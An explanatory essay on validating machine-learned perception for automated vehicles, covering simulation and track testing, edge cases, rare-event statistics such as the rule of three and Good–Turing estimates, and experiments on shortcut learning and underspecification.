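# Rare edge cases in the testing of machine-learned perception: what simulation and closed tracks miss, and how validation differs from training

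## How learned perception works and how it is tested

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by computer for some or all of a journey. To do this, it needs a continuously updated description of where the lane goes, what is nearby and how fast those objects are moving. Learned perception produces this description from the signals of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers fit a model to a large number of recorded examples instead of writing rules for recognising a cyclist or a kerb, and the model then interprets scenes outside those examples. Its answers are mostly good, but it is less reliable with obstacles that were scarce or absent in the examples, which are also the obstacles that a test is least likely to contain.

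### From sensor signal to braking

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes the common design as a chain of modules. Perception identifies objects and road structure, localization estimates the vehicle's position and motion, planning works out a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking commands. Many systems also have a prediction step, which forecasts where other road users will go.

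Suppose a man pushes a handcart out from behind a parked van, 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The camera produces a grid of colour values and the lidar a cloud of points, some of which lie on the cart. The perception model converts these numbers into a list of detected objects, each with a box giving its position and size, a class label such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software discards boxes that score below a threshold, since otherwise the car would brake for shadows and steam. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next to calculate the cart's speed and direction. The prediction step extends that movement over the next few seconds and predicts that the cart will be in the middle of the lane. The planner calculates that the two paths cross and commands hard braking. At 7.5 metres per second squared,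 the car needs 15 metres to stop, leaving 5 metres to spare, ignoring delays in the computer and the brakes.

A perception error puts wrong information in the object list, and the planner then works correctly from bad input. Say the cart scores below the threshold for the first half-second, perhaps because the training images included very few handcarts. The car covers 7.5 metres at full speed, has 12.5 metres left to brake, and hits the cart at about 22 km/h. The model can also draw the right box but give it the wrong label (an object labelled "parked vehicle" has no forecast movement), put the box in the wrong place, or report an object that is not there. A false report can make the car brake unnecessarily, and the driver behind may run into it.

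In a prediction error, the list is right, with the man and cart at the correct place and speed, but the forecast has him stopping at the edge of the lane. In a planning error, the list and the forecast are both right, but the planner leaves too little room. Crashes caused by perception, prediction and planning errors would look much the same to a bystander, and engineers need the logs of what each module passed to the next to tell them apart. This is harder in end-to-end systems, where a single learned model replaces part or all of the chain and there may be no list to inspect.

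Most perception errors harm nobody. If a model misses a cart that stays on the far pavement, the error has no effect on the drive. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) makes the same point with a car that fails to slow down properly, where the hazard becomes an event only when a pedestrian is near. A model's error rate, counted over images, therefore doesn't directly measure how often a car will crash.

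### Training, test sets and the two meanings of "validation"

Training begins with recordings in which people or other software have marked the right answers, typically by drawing a labelled box around every object. The model produces its own boxes for an image, a formula measures how far they are from the marked ones, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that distance. Engineers repeat this over the whole collection many times. The procedure favours any cue that goes with the right answer in the data, even if it is unrelated to the object. Such unrelated cues, called spurious features, fail when they no longer occur together with the right answer.

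Engineers keep part of the collection out of training, as a held-out test set, to measure how well the finished model does on images it was not trained on. The score is a fair estimate only for new data of the same kind. If the recording cars went out only in dry months, the test images come only from dry months too. Rare objects may be missing from the test set altogether. If a collection has three images of handcarts and a tenth of all its images are set aside at random, the chance that the test set contains no handcart is about 73%. If the test set does include one and the model misses it, the average score barely changes.

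Machine-learning engineers and safety engineers use the word "validation" differently, which causes confusion. Machine-learning engineers often hold out a further portion of data, the "validation set", to help tune a model by comparing versions of it and deciding when to stop training. Safety engineers use "validation" to mean gathering evidence that a finished system is acceptably safe for its intended use. From here on, the word has this second meaning.

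Safety engineers also distinguish validation from verification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which concerns a pedestrian emergency brake with a machine-learned component, uses "verification" to mean checking that the system meets its requirements in hazardous scenarios the developer already knows about. Validation comes afterwards and involves searching for hazardous scenarios the developer does not know about. Developers use simulators for both training and validation, but the two uses place different demands on the simulator.

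### Where the tests take place

The cheapest test is replay. Engineers feed the software camera and lidar recordings from earlier drives, or from public collections such as KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, and compare its output with the marked answers. The road, the people and the sensor signals are all real, but the car cannot affect the scene because the recording stays the same whatever the software outputs. Replay is therefore an open-loop test, unlike a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next.

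The handcart example shows how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. Suppose a human driver met the cart during a recording drive, noticed the man early and stopped comfortably. The cart is in view for five seconds, or 50 frames at ten frames per second, and the model under test misses it in the first five. In open loop, the model scores 45 out of 50. The miss does not affect the later frames, which show the cart getting closer gradually because the human driver was braking. In closed loop, the same five misses keep the car at full speed for half a second. The car is then 7.5 metres further on than it should be, every later image differs from the recording, and the run ends in the collision at 22 km/h. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several experiments in which offline and online evaluation disagreed about which inputs cause failures.

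Closed-loop testing without a road requires a program to generate the images that the recording lacks. Simulators built on game engines use computer graphics for this. In CARLA, an open-source simulator common in research, designers provide three-dimensional models of streets, cars and people, the engine draws the camera view from the simulated car's current position, and equations for tyres and brakes determine how the car moves. The driving software is the only real component. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera frame with a similar simulated one and mark four visible differences, in the general look of the image, the vehicle models, the road markings and the road users. They note that whether such differences alter test results is a separate question. These simulators also contain only the objects that someone has modelled, so a handcart is missing unless someone has built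 one.

Neural reconstruction starts from a recording instead. A neural network learns the shape and appearance of one recorded street and can then draw it from positions the recording car never occupied, such as 7.5 metres further on. The parked van looks like the actual van because its surface comes from camera images. The result is still synthetic, because the new viewpoint, the surfaces that no camera caught and the movements of any road user whom engineers add or shift are all modelled.

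Generated video worlds are produced frame by frame by a generative model trained on a large amount of driving video, and they need not match any particular street. In interactive versions, each frame also depends on the car's latest steering and braking. An engineer could ask for a handcart in fog, and the model would generate the whole scene. Such a test uses one learned model to evaluate another, since the generative model determines the layout, appearance and motion, including how the cart rolls and whether it is still there after a van has briefly hidden it.

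In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the physical onboard computer to simulated signals, so that the test includes its actual processing delays. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car responds to surroundings that are partly or wholly virtual. These labels are used loosely, and two tests called "hardware in the loop" may have very little in common, so Lambertenghi and colleagues record separately, for each study, whether the scenario, the other road users, the sensing, the localization, the vehicle's motion and the control computer were real or simulated.

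On a closed track, the car, its sensors, the asphalt and the daylight are real, but the obstacles are staged, usually with dummies, soft car-shaped targets and props. Testers have to decide beforehand what the obstacles will be and how they will move. A team at the University of Waterloo, working with the motoring association AAA, ran six scenarios involving pedestrians, other vehicles and road debris. Its report, *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing*, compares real actors on a track, surrogate actors on a track, simulation, and a mixed mode that combines a real car on a track with virtual elements.

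On public roads, everything the system perceives is real, but testers can't control when a handcart appears, so a test fleet may drive a very long way without encountering one.

Regulators want several of these settings used together. *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises a proposal that would require virtual, track and real-world testing. UN News (2026) reported in June that UN rules oblige manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria". Showing that a simulator is credible for an obstacle nobody has thought of is much harder than that phrase suggests.

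### Edge cases and unknown hazards

Every developer limits its system to an operational design domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as city streets below 70 km/h without snow. Handcarts are hard to exclude this way because they appear on those same streets in dry weather and daylight.

People in the field call an obstacle like this an edge case, meaning either that it is rare in the world or that it is scarce in the training data. The two often coincide, but not always. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman (2026), an engineer with about thirty years in self-driving safety, prefers the second meaning, which covers anything under-represented in or missing from the training data, even if it is common on the street. High-visibility vests are an ordinary sight, for example, but they are an edge case for a model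 whose training drives avoided construction zones. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked scenes with rain and roadworks.

An edge case can also consist entirely of familiar things. Koopman's best example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If the pole is loose, the person is a construction worker and the car should wait until the sign turns to "slow". Any decent dataset has plenty of people, poles and signs but few examples of this combination, and an engineer who counts labels will not notice if it is missing.

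Koopman also holds that, unless equipment has failed, any mistake by the vehicle shows by definition that it met an edge case. This argument is effective against companies that use "edge case" as an excuse, which is largely why he makes it. But a definition that covers every such mistake doesn't help testers predict where mistakes will happen, and it doesn't allow for a model failing on something it had plenty of examples of. For testing, it seems better to keep only the first part of his definition, that an edge case is a situation missing or scarce in the data and tests behind a system, usually but not necessarily because it is rare on the road.

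Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together too common to ignore. Koopman compares them to lottery prizes. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no prize of a million dollars or more, and might conclude that such prizes don't exist.

A car that misses a handcart need not have anything wrong with it in the ordinary sense. Every chip and cable may work as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from electrical and electronic faults. For hazards without a fault there is ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers systems that depend on complex sensors and processing to assess their surroundings. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data of Production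 Vehicles*, give a clear account of its central scheme. A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour in the system, and it is either known or unknown, which makes four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

When an engineer finds the missed handcart in a log, the scenario moves from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous). If retraining fixes the fault, it moves to area 1 (known and not hazardous). Because "hazardous" refers to a particular system and "known" to its developer, the same handcart can be in area 1 for one company and area 3 for another, and a software update may make it hazardous again without the developer noticing. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so one frequent and deadly scenario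 can carry more risk than a thousand trivial ones.

Area 3 covers situations that are both unknown and unsafe. For known hazards, the standard recommends checking components, such as the sensing or the planning software, and the complete vehicle. For unknown hazards, its recommended methods include exploration on real roads and long-term fleet testing (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*). Developers may also vary the parameters of a scenario, systematically or at random, to look for new hazards. This can reveal an unexpected combination of speed and distance, but it is unlikely to reveal a hazard involving an object, such as a handcart, that the parameters don't include.

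None of this measures the size of area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (the standard's acronym), a 2023 literature review, identifies 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. If a team stops finding new hazards, there may be few left, or the team may have been looking in the wrong places.

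## The statistics of rare events

A team that has stopped finding new hazards can still calculate in a few lines how much its test driving rules out, which is less than most people expect.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of killing someone in every mile it drives, and that one mile has no effect on the next. The probability of *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a record with no deaths would have a 5% chance of occurring, so engineers set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For very small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *np* = 3 and the bound is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, three million miles without a death only just exclude a rate of one death per million miles at 95% confidence.

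*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to American roads. Human drivers there had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Testing for less severe events takes far fewer miles because they happen more often. A car would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matched the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to do the same for reported crashes.

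The test is also hard for safe cars to pass. A car as deadly as the average human driver would complete 275 million miles without a death 5% of the time, as intended. But a car twice as safe would do so only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%. If one death occurs during the test, the car must drive about 435 million miles in total to establish the same bound.

Kalra and Paddock then asked how many miles a car would have to drive to show that it is better than human drivers. If its true death rate is 20% lower, it would need about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. A bigger fleet could finish the test in fewer years, but would still have to drive the same total distance. The human death rate used for comparison also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to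 1.09 in 2013. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The warning is fair, but the 275 million figure comes from the exact formula, and the 5 billion figure corresponds to about 43 deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

A more serious difficulty is that *p* doesn't stay constant, because developers change the software throughout a test programme, often in response to what the test reveals. Retraining can shift parameters throughout a perception model, so a version that has learned to detect handcarts may have become slightly worse at detecting pushchairs. Suppose a company collects its 275 million clean miles with ten successive versions, each driving an equal share. The version it wants to sell has driven only 27.5 million miles, which gives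 a bound of 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. The company can add the other 247.5 million miles only by assuming that no update made the car more dangerous, which is part of what the test was supposed to check.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who has worked on the same problem accepts that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case. If a safety claim fails even when every mile counts in full, it was too optimistic. That seems the right way to use the rule of three.

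### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before its first test mile. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this is unrealistic, since nobody puts a car on the road without earlier evidence that it is safe. They propose a form of Bayesian inference in which an assessor starts with probabilities for the possible death rates and updates them as the miles accumulate.

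An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible rate, and an assessor would have to invent most of them. When the test contains few deaths or none, the result can be determined by these invented numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design target". The method searches all the probability distributions that fit those statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

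In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the target is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car has met it. The least favourable distribution assigns the remaining 10% to a car only just worse than a human driver, because that car is the hardest to tell from a good one. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1 (95%) to claim that it is at least as safe as a human. A car at the human rate has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the target has a 99% chance. Driving that far without a death multiplies the odds by 2.1, from 9 to 19, so the assessor needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

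The driving therefore reduces doubt from 10% to 5%, and the rest of the confidence existed before the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this prior confidence could come from a separate safety subsystem that can stop the car, has no learned parts, and is simple enough for engineers to verify. This works well for many faults. If the learned perception misses an obstacle, however, the subsystem helps only if it detects the obstacle in some other way, perhaps directly from the lidar points. An assessor would need good grounds for 90% confidence that it would detect obstacles nobody has listed, and it is hard to see what those grounds would be.

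The method can also be much stricter than the classical calculation. For a record with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues find that, even with the 90% starting confidence, the method requires 78.9 billion miles to support a claim for which RAND's approach requires about 5 billion.

It also gives the test mileage needed after a software change. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further test. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had a strong belief that the old version would meet the target but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

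The 2020 paper argues against basing safety decisions on extrapolation from an improving trend, though some developers might prefer to point to one. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability-growth models, which can extrapolate such a trend, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements (the occasions when a human driver took over). They found the models potentially useful for planning tests.

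Estimates of rare failures depend on what the logs record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. In their example it makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes, two of them needless interventions and two missed hazards. An assessor whose log records only the total number of mistakes can't tell whether none, some or all of the four were missed hazards. They show that assessors who try to allow for this by being cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with a detailed log, engineers have to do some guessing, because once a car has braked they must reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

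### Two cases with the same record

Counting deaths or failures per mile leaves out their causes. Koopman's best-known argument is about the number of different causes. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, starts from a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. Testing for up to ten times that distance means up to a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman then supposes that the car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles, and compares two ways that rate could arise.

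The short list has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The long list has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both lists add up to one surprise per million miles, or about 1,000 in a billion miles. With the short list, the car meets each kind about ten times over that distance, and the chance that a given kind never turns up is about 1 in 22,000. The engineers will almost certainly see every kind and, with luck, fix them all.

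The long list has 100,000 kinds of event, each occurring once per 100 billion miles on average. In a billion miles, the car meets any given kind an average of 0.01 times, so about 1% of the kinds, or 995, turn up. If the engineers fix all of those, 99,005 remain, and the car meets one every 1.01 million miles on average. Before the repairs it met one every million miles, so the improvement is about 1%.

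| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | practically all | about 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | practically none | about 990 |
| Kinds met exactly twice | practically none | about 5 |
| Miles between surprises after all fixes | practically unlimited | 1.01 million |

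More driving would lower the surprise rate, but very slowly. Halving the rate on the long list would take about 69 billion test miles, and cutting it tenfold would take about 230 billion.

The arithmetic in Koopman's example is correct, but the example doesn't specify what proportion of unsafe surprises would be fatal. If one in a hundred killed somebody, a car with a surprise every 1.01 million miles would cause a death about every 101 million miles, which is close to the human rate of one per 92 million. If one in ten did, the car would be far worse than a human driver. The example also assumes that every repair works, which is optimistic. In his more recent essay on edge cases, Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to remove the fault, and he suspects that end-to-end models make such repairs harder.

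### Estimating what the test has not met

An engineer with a log of 1,000 surprises can estimate the probability that the next one will be of a new kind, even without knowing how many kinds exist. The estimate, developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations, here 1,000. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts that Good and Turing worked on a problem of this sort during the effort to break the German Enigma ciphers.

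In a log of 1,000 surprises, each one whose kind appears only once would have been new to an engineer who had seen only the other 999. The share of such surprises in the log therefore estimates how often the next surprise will be of a new kind.

For the long list, 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of kinds seen only once, so the engineer estimates that 99% of future surprises will be of new kinds. Surprises occur once per million miles, so new kinds will appear about once per 1.01 million miles. This is correct, and the engineer reached it without knowing that there were 100,000 kinds or that they were equally common. For the short list, the log contains practically no kinds seen only once, so the estimated share of new kinds is close to zero.

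The count goes wrong if the engineers repair each fault as soon as they see it. Each kind on the short list would then appear once and remain in the log as a kind seen once. The formula would put the share of new surprises at 100% when practically none were left. One remedy is to run an old, unrepaired version on the later recordings and count its mistakes too. A simpler one is to compare periods. With the short list, the car would meet about 99 new kinds in the first half of the billion miles and about one in the second half. With the long list, it would meet 499 and then 496. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (Koopman, 2020) recommends tracking the arrival of new surprises this way, separately for perception and planning. It adds that a long gap between new surprises shows only that further searching has become expensive.

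Surprises also need to arrive independently. In a paper excerpted on the same blog, Koopman, Kane and Black give examples where they don't, such as Halloween costumes, blizzards and clock changes. A test that ends in September may include no trick-or-treaters, and the whole fleet then encounters them on the same evening, before anyone can prepare a fix.

Someone also has to decide which situations count as the same kind. A handcart under a blue tarpaulin could be a new kind or just another handcart, and finer distinctions produce more kinds seen only once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the Good–Turing idea from unseen situations to those with fewer than a set minimum of examples. Using movement data from two people wearing sensors, they divided 14 activities into 78 situations by sensor tilt and movement intensity, and the share of probability in poorly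 covered situations rose. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

That 95% should not be applied to driving. Pal and colleagues calculated it from the observed frequencies, without the Good–Turing correction for situations that never appeared. With 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes, most codes were bound to have few patients. A car company could use the same method on its own logs, but the result would mean little unless the company also gave its rule for deciding which situations count as the same kind.

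### Ordinary things in rare combinations

Ordinary things can combine to produce a long list of rare events. If 50 things, such as a pushchair, an open van door or a low sun, each appear independently in 1% of a car's encounters with other road users, any particular trio appears on average once in a million encounters. But there are 19,600 possible trios, and about one encounter in 72 contains at least three of the 50 things. A collection of 100,000 encounters would include about 1,000 examples of each thing, but only about 1,900 of the different trios.

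Multiplication overstates the problem because conditions on real roads are correlated. Umbrellas come with rain, so a model that has seen plenty of rain has seen plenty of umbrellas. Most combinations of three also need no special treatment, since a car that can handle a pushchair and a low sun separately can usually handle both at once. Koopman, Kane and Black distinguish corner cases from edge cases. A corner case is a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. In their usage, it is an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination has some new effect that the system can't handle without extra design work. The multiplication therefore gives an upper limit on the number of problems. The true number depends on how the model handles combinations, which can't be determined by counting them.

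### What a designed test can contain

If rare events take too long to occur on the road, testers can stage them in simulation or on closed tracks. In his 2018 slides, Koopman objects that each method "only tests things you have thought of". His later example is a test car that had trouble with kangaroos in Australia because its distance estimate relied on an animal's feet being on the ground. Even a billion simulated miles would not have revealed the fault if the simulation had no kangaroos.

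Koopman explains that driving a billion real miles measures how often the car fails and also exposes it to the unusual events that occur over that distance. Simulation can repeat the measurement any number of times, but someone has to supply the events. He therefore concludes that a developer who wants to simulate a billion representative miles needs a billion miles of real driving data.

Replaying ten million recorded miles a hundred times in a simulator gives no new information about what happens on roads, so it can't support a claim such as "the car is safe over a billion representative miles". Collecting enough real miles is less demanding than it sounds because, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out, a human can drive the car that records the data, so nobody has to trust unproven software for a billion miles. Developers can also reuse the recordings to test each new version, which reduces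 the need to collect more miles after a software change. However, Koopman notes that the recording cars should carry the same sensors as the final product. Someone also has to find the odd events in the recordings, possibly with the help of a perception model that overlooks them.

A billion recorded miles would contain only about 995 of the 100,000 kinds of rare event on the long list, and the next billion would contain almost entirely different ones.

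The objection is weaker for combinations, which a program can vary automatically. Engineers can also test dangerous combinations more often than they occur, then weight the results to reflect their real frequency, a technique called importance sampling. But the program cannot test an object that is not on its list, like the handcart mentioned earlier.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a developer could reach 100% on some coverage measure without knowing the probability of a crash. To calculate that probability, the developer must multiply the failure rate in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs in service, then add the products. Coverage measures record which types the developer has tested, but normally leave out how often each type occurs.

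They also use a simple model to compare testing by scenario with random driving, and find that neither is always better. Suppose a car has one fault, which appears in one of every million situations the car meets, and the developer can run a million tests. Random driving misses the fault about 37% of the time. Suppose instead that the developer divides driving into 1,000 types of scenario and runs 1,000 tests of each. If the fault belongs to a rare type that makes up 0.01% of driving, it appears in 1% of that type's tests, and 1,000 tests will almost certainly find it. If it belongs to a common type that makes up 10% of driving, it appears in only one of every 100,000 tests of that type, and the developer misses it 99% of the time. If it involves an object that appears in none of the 1,000 types, no number of these tests will find it.

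A fixed set of tests has a further drawback, known in software engineering as the pesticide paradox. When engineers repair a car until it passes, the faults that remain are the ones those tests don't detect. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that a repaired design needs new test material.

### Is the tail heavy, and can a model generalise?

A long tail is called heavy if its rare kinds make up a large part of the total. The long list is an extreme example that Koopman invented to make a point. He is fairly cautious about whether real roads resemble it. His 2018 slide showing a heavy tail has a question mark in its title, and in 2026 he wrote only that the distribution "might be so heavy-tail" that catching enough rare events would be impractical.

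His 2020 post gives a milder version as a rule of thumb, in which the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems and the other 90% cause the remaining 10%. About 900 of the 1,000 surprises in a billion miles would then come from kinds the car meets repeatedly, and fixing those would lengthen the interval between surprises from one million miles to about ten million. That is a much larger improvement than the 1% for the long list, though it may still fall short of what a driverless car needs.

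There is evidence of long tails in other software. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Edward Adams of faults in large IBM systems. More than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Rare faults can therefore be the majority, though the study doesn't show that they cause most failures. Zhao and colleagues in fact use these bugs to argue that a test which finds only such faults may barely improve safety. The evidence also comes from programs that didn't have to recognise anything in camera images.

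A heavy tail of perception surprises is plausible, but neither Koopman's examples nor the IBM figures establish it. A developer could test it by driving a very large distance with one unchanged version of its system and publishing how many kinds of surprise occurred once, twice and more often, along with the rule it used to tell the kinds apart.

The other doubtful assumption is that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. Learned models don't store a separate rule for each object, so training on a handcart might also help with a wheelbarrow. Suppose the 100,000 kinds on the long list fall into 10,000 families of ten, and training on one member fixes its whole family. A billion test miles would then lengthen the interval between surprises to only about 1.1 million miles. With 100 families of 1,000, each family appears every 100 million miles, and the long list behaves exactly like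 the short one. The length of the tail therefore depends on how the model generalizes as well as on what appears on the road.

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman's summary of a 2018 position paper, recommends generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situations. It also calls for cars that can detect when they have met something unfamiliar, which would help even if the model could not identify the object. For example, a car that brakes for anything solid in its lane doesn't need to distinguish a handcart from a sofa.

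The kangaroo case is a reason not to rely too heavily on this kind of generalization. Estimating an animal's distance from where its feet touch the ground is a sensible general method that presumably works for dogs and deer, but it failed for kangaroos because they broke an assumption that all the earlier animals had satisfied. Whether one more handcart in the training data also helps a model with sofas depends on which cues the model has learned to use, and we can't determine that from the number of miles driven.

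## Experiments on what perception models learn

Training favours any cue that correlates with the right answer, whatever the reason for the correlation, because the loss function measures only error. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a model can reduce its error by using grass as a cue for cows, and may miss a cow on a beach.

### People in bright yellow

The early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing shows how this could affect a car. Koopman suggests that when fair-weather training data contain no yellow raincoats, a system may learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

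In a simplified example with invented numbers, a detector has to decide whether a tall, narrow shape is a person or a sign on a post. It adds up points for "person" and converts the total *t* into a confidence score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A head and shoulders add 3 points, which gives 95%. Some distant yellow warning signs look enough like a person to get 1 point, or 73%, so the detector reports people who aren't there. The training algorithm can correct this by subtracting 5 points for bright yellow, which brings those signs down to −4 points, or 2%. Nobody in the training data wears yellow, so the subtraction doesn't lower any person's score there. On the road, a construction worker in a yellow vest gets 3 − 5 = −2 points, or 12%, and software that discards everything below 50% leaves the worker out of the object list.

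The problem barely affects the score on a held-out test set from the same collection. Suppose the set contains 10,000 people, two of them in yellow, and the model detects 9,498 of the other 9,998. It scores 95.00% if it also detects the two in yellow, and 94.98% if it misses both. A different random sample of 10,000 people would typically shift the score by about 0.2 percentage points, ten times that difference. But at a roadworks site where half the people wear yellow, a model that misses everyone in yellow would miss more than half the people there.

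A separate score for people in yellow would be more useful, but two people are too few to measure it reliably. A model that detects 78% of people in yellow would still miss both about 5% of the time, so two misses barely rule out a detection rate that high. Someone would also have to suspect beforehand that yellow mattered.

Koopman mentions the real case only in a footnote and gives no detection rates. His diagnosis is believable, but the evidence that models learn this way comes from controlled experiments.

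### Shortcuts and underspecification

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A rule based on a spurious feature is a shortcut in this sense.

In one demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would score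 perfectly on a test set with the same layout.

Which rule a network learns depends partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the position shortcut. The formula that measures error during training also matters, because the usual one for classification tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the yellow example, the distant signs are down to 2% after the subtraction, so almost no error remains to make the model learn a sign's outline.

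Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans that worked well on scans from some hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was there.

Several rules can fit the same data, and the test score does not determine which one a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and they found that models with equal test scores can behave differently outside the test. For example, a developer might train the same detector twice from different random starting values and get 95% both times. One version might miss people in yellow while the other misses people beside lamp posts,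 and the developer could not use the score to choose between them.

Two versions of a model with matching scores may rely on different cues, which is another reason for engineers not to count the earlier version's test miles as evidence for the retrained one.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

Biologists leave motion-triggered cameras in the wild for months, so each camera photographs many animals against one background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest to measure how much a model depends on location. They trained a classifier on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images the same cameras took on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training.

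The classifier named the wrong species in 19% of images from the familiar places and 41% of images from the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal, which removed most of the background, lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate for the new places was still more than twice as high, so background explains only part of the difference. Unfamiliar animals don't explain it, because the same species occurred in similar proportions in both sets of places. The cameras also differed in lighting, model and viewing angle.

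Training on more images from the same ten places hardly helped. The classifier correctly identified 80.6% of the cropped animals at new places when trained on a quarter of the images, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Increasing the number of training places from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected that many more places would narrow the gap in accuracy between familiar and new places.

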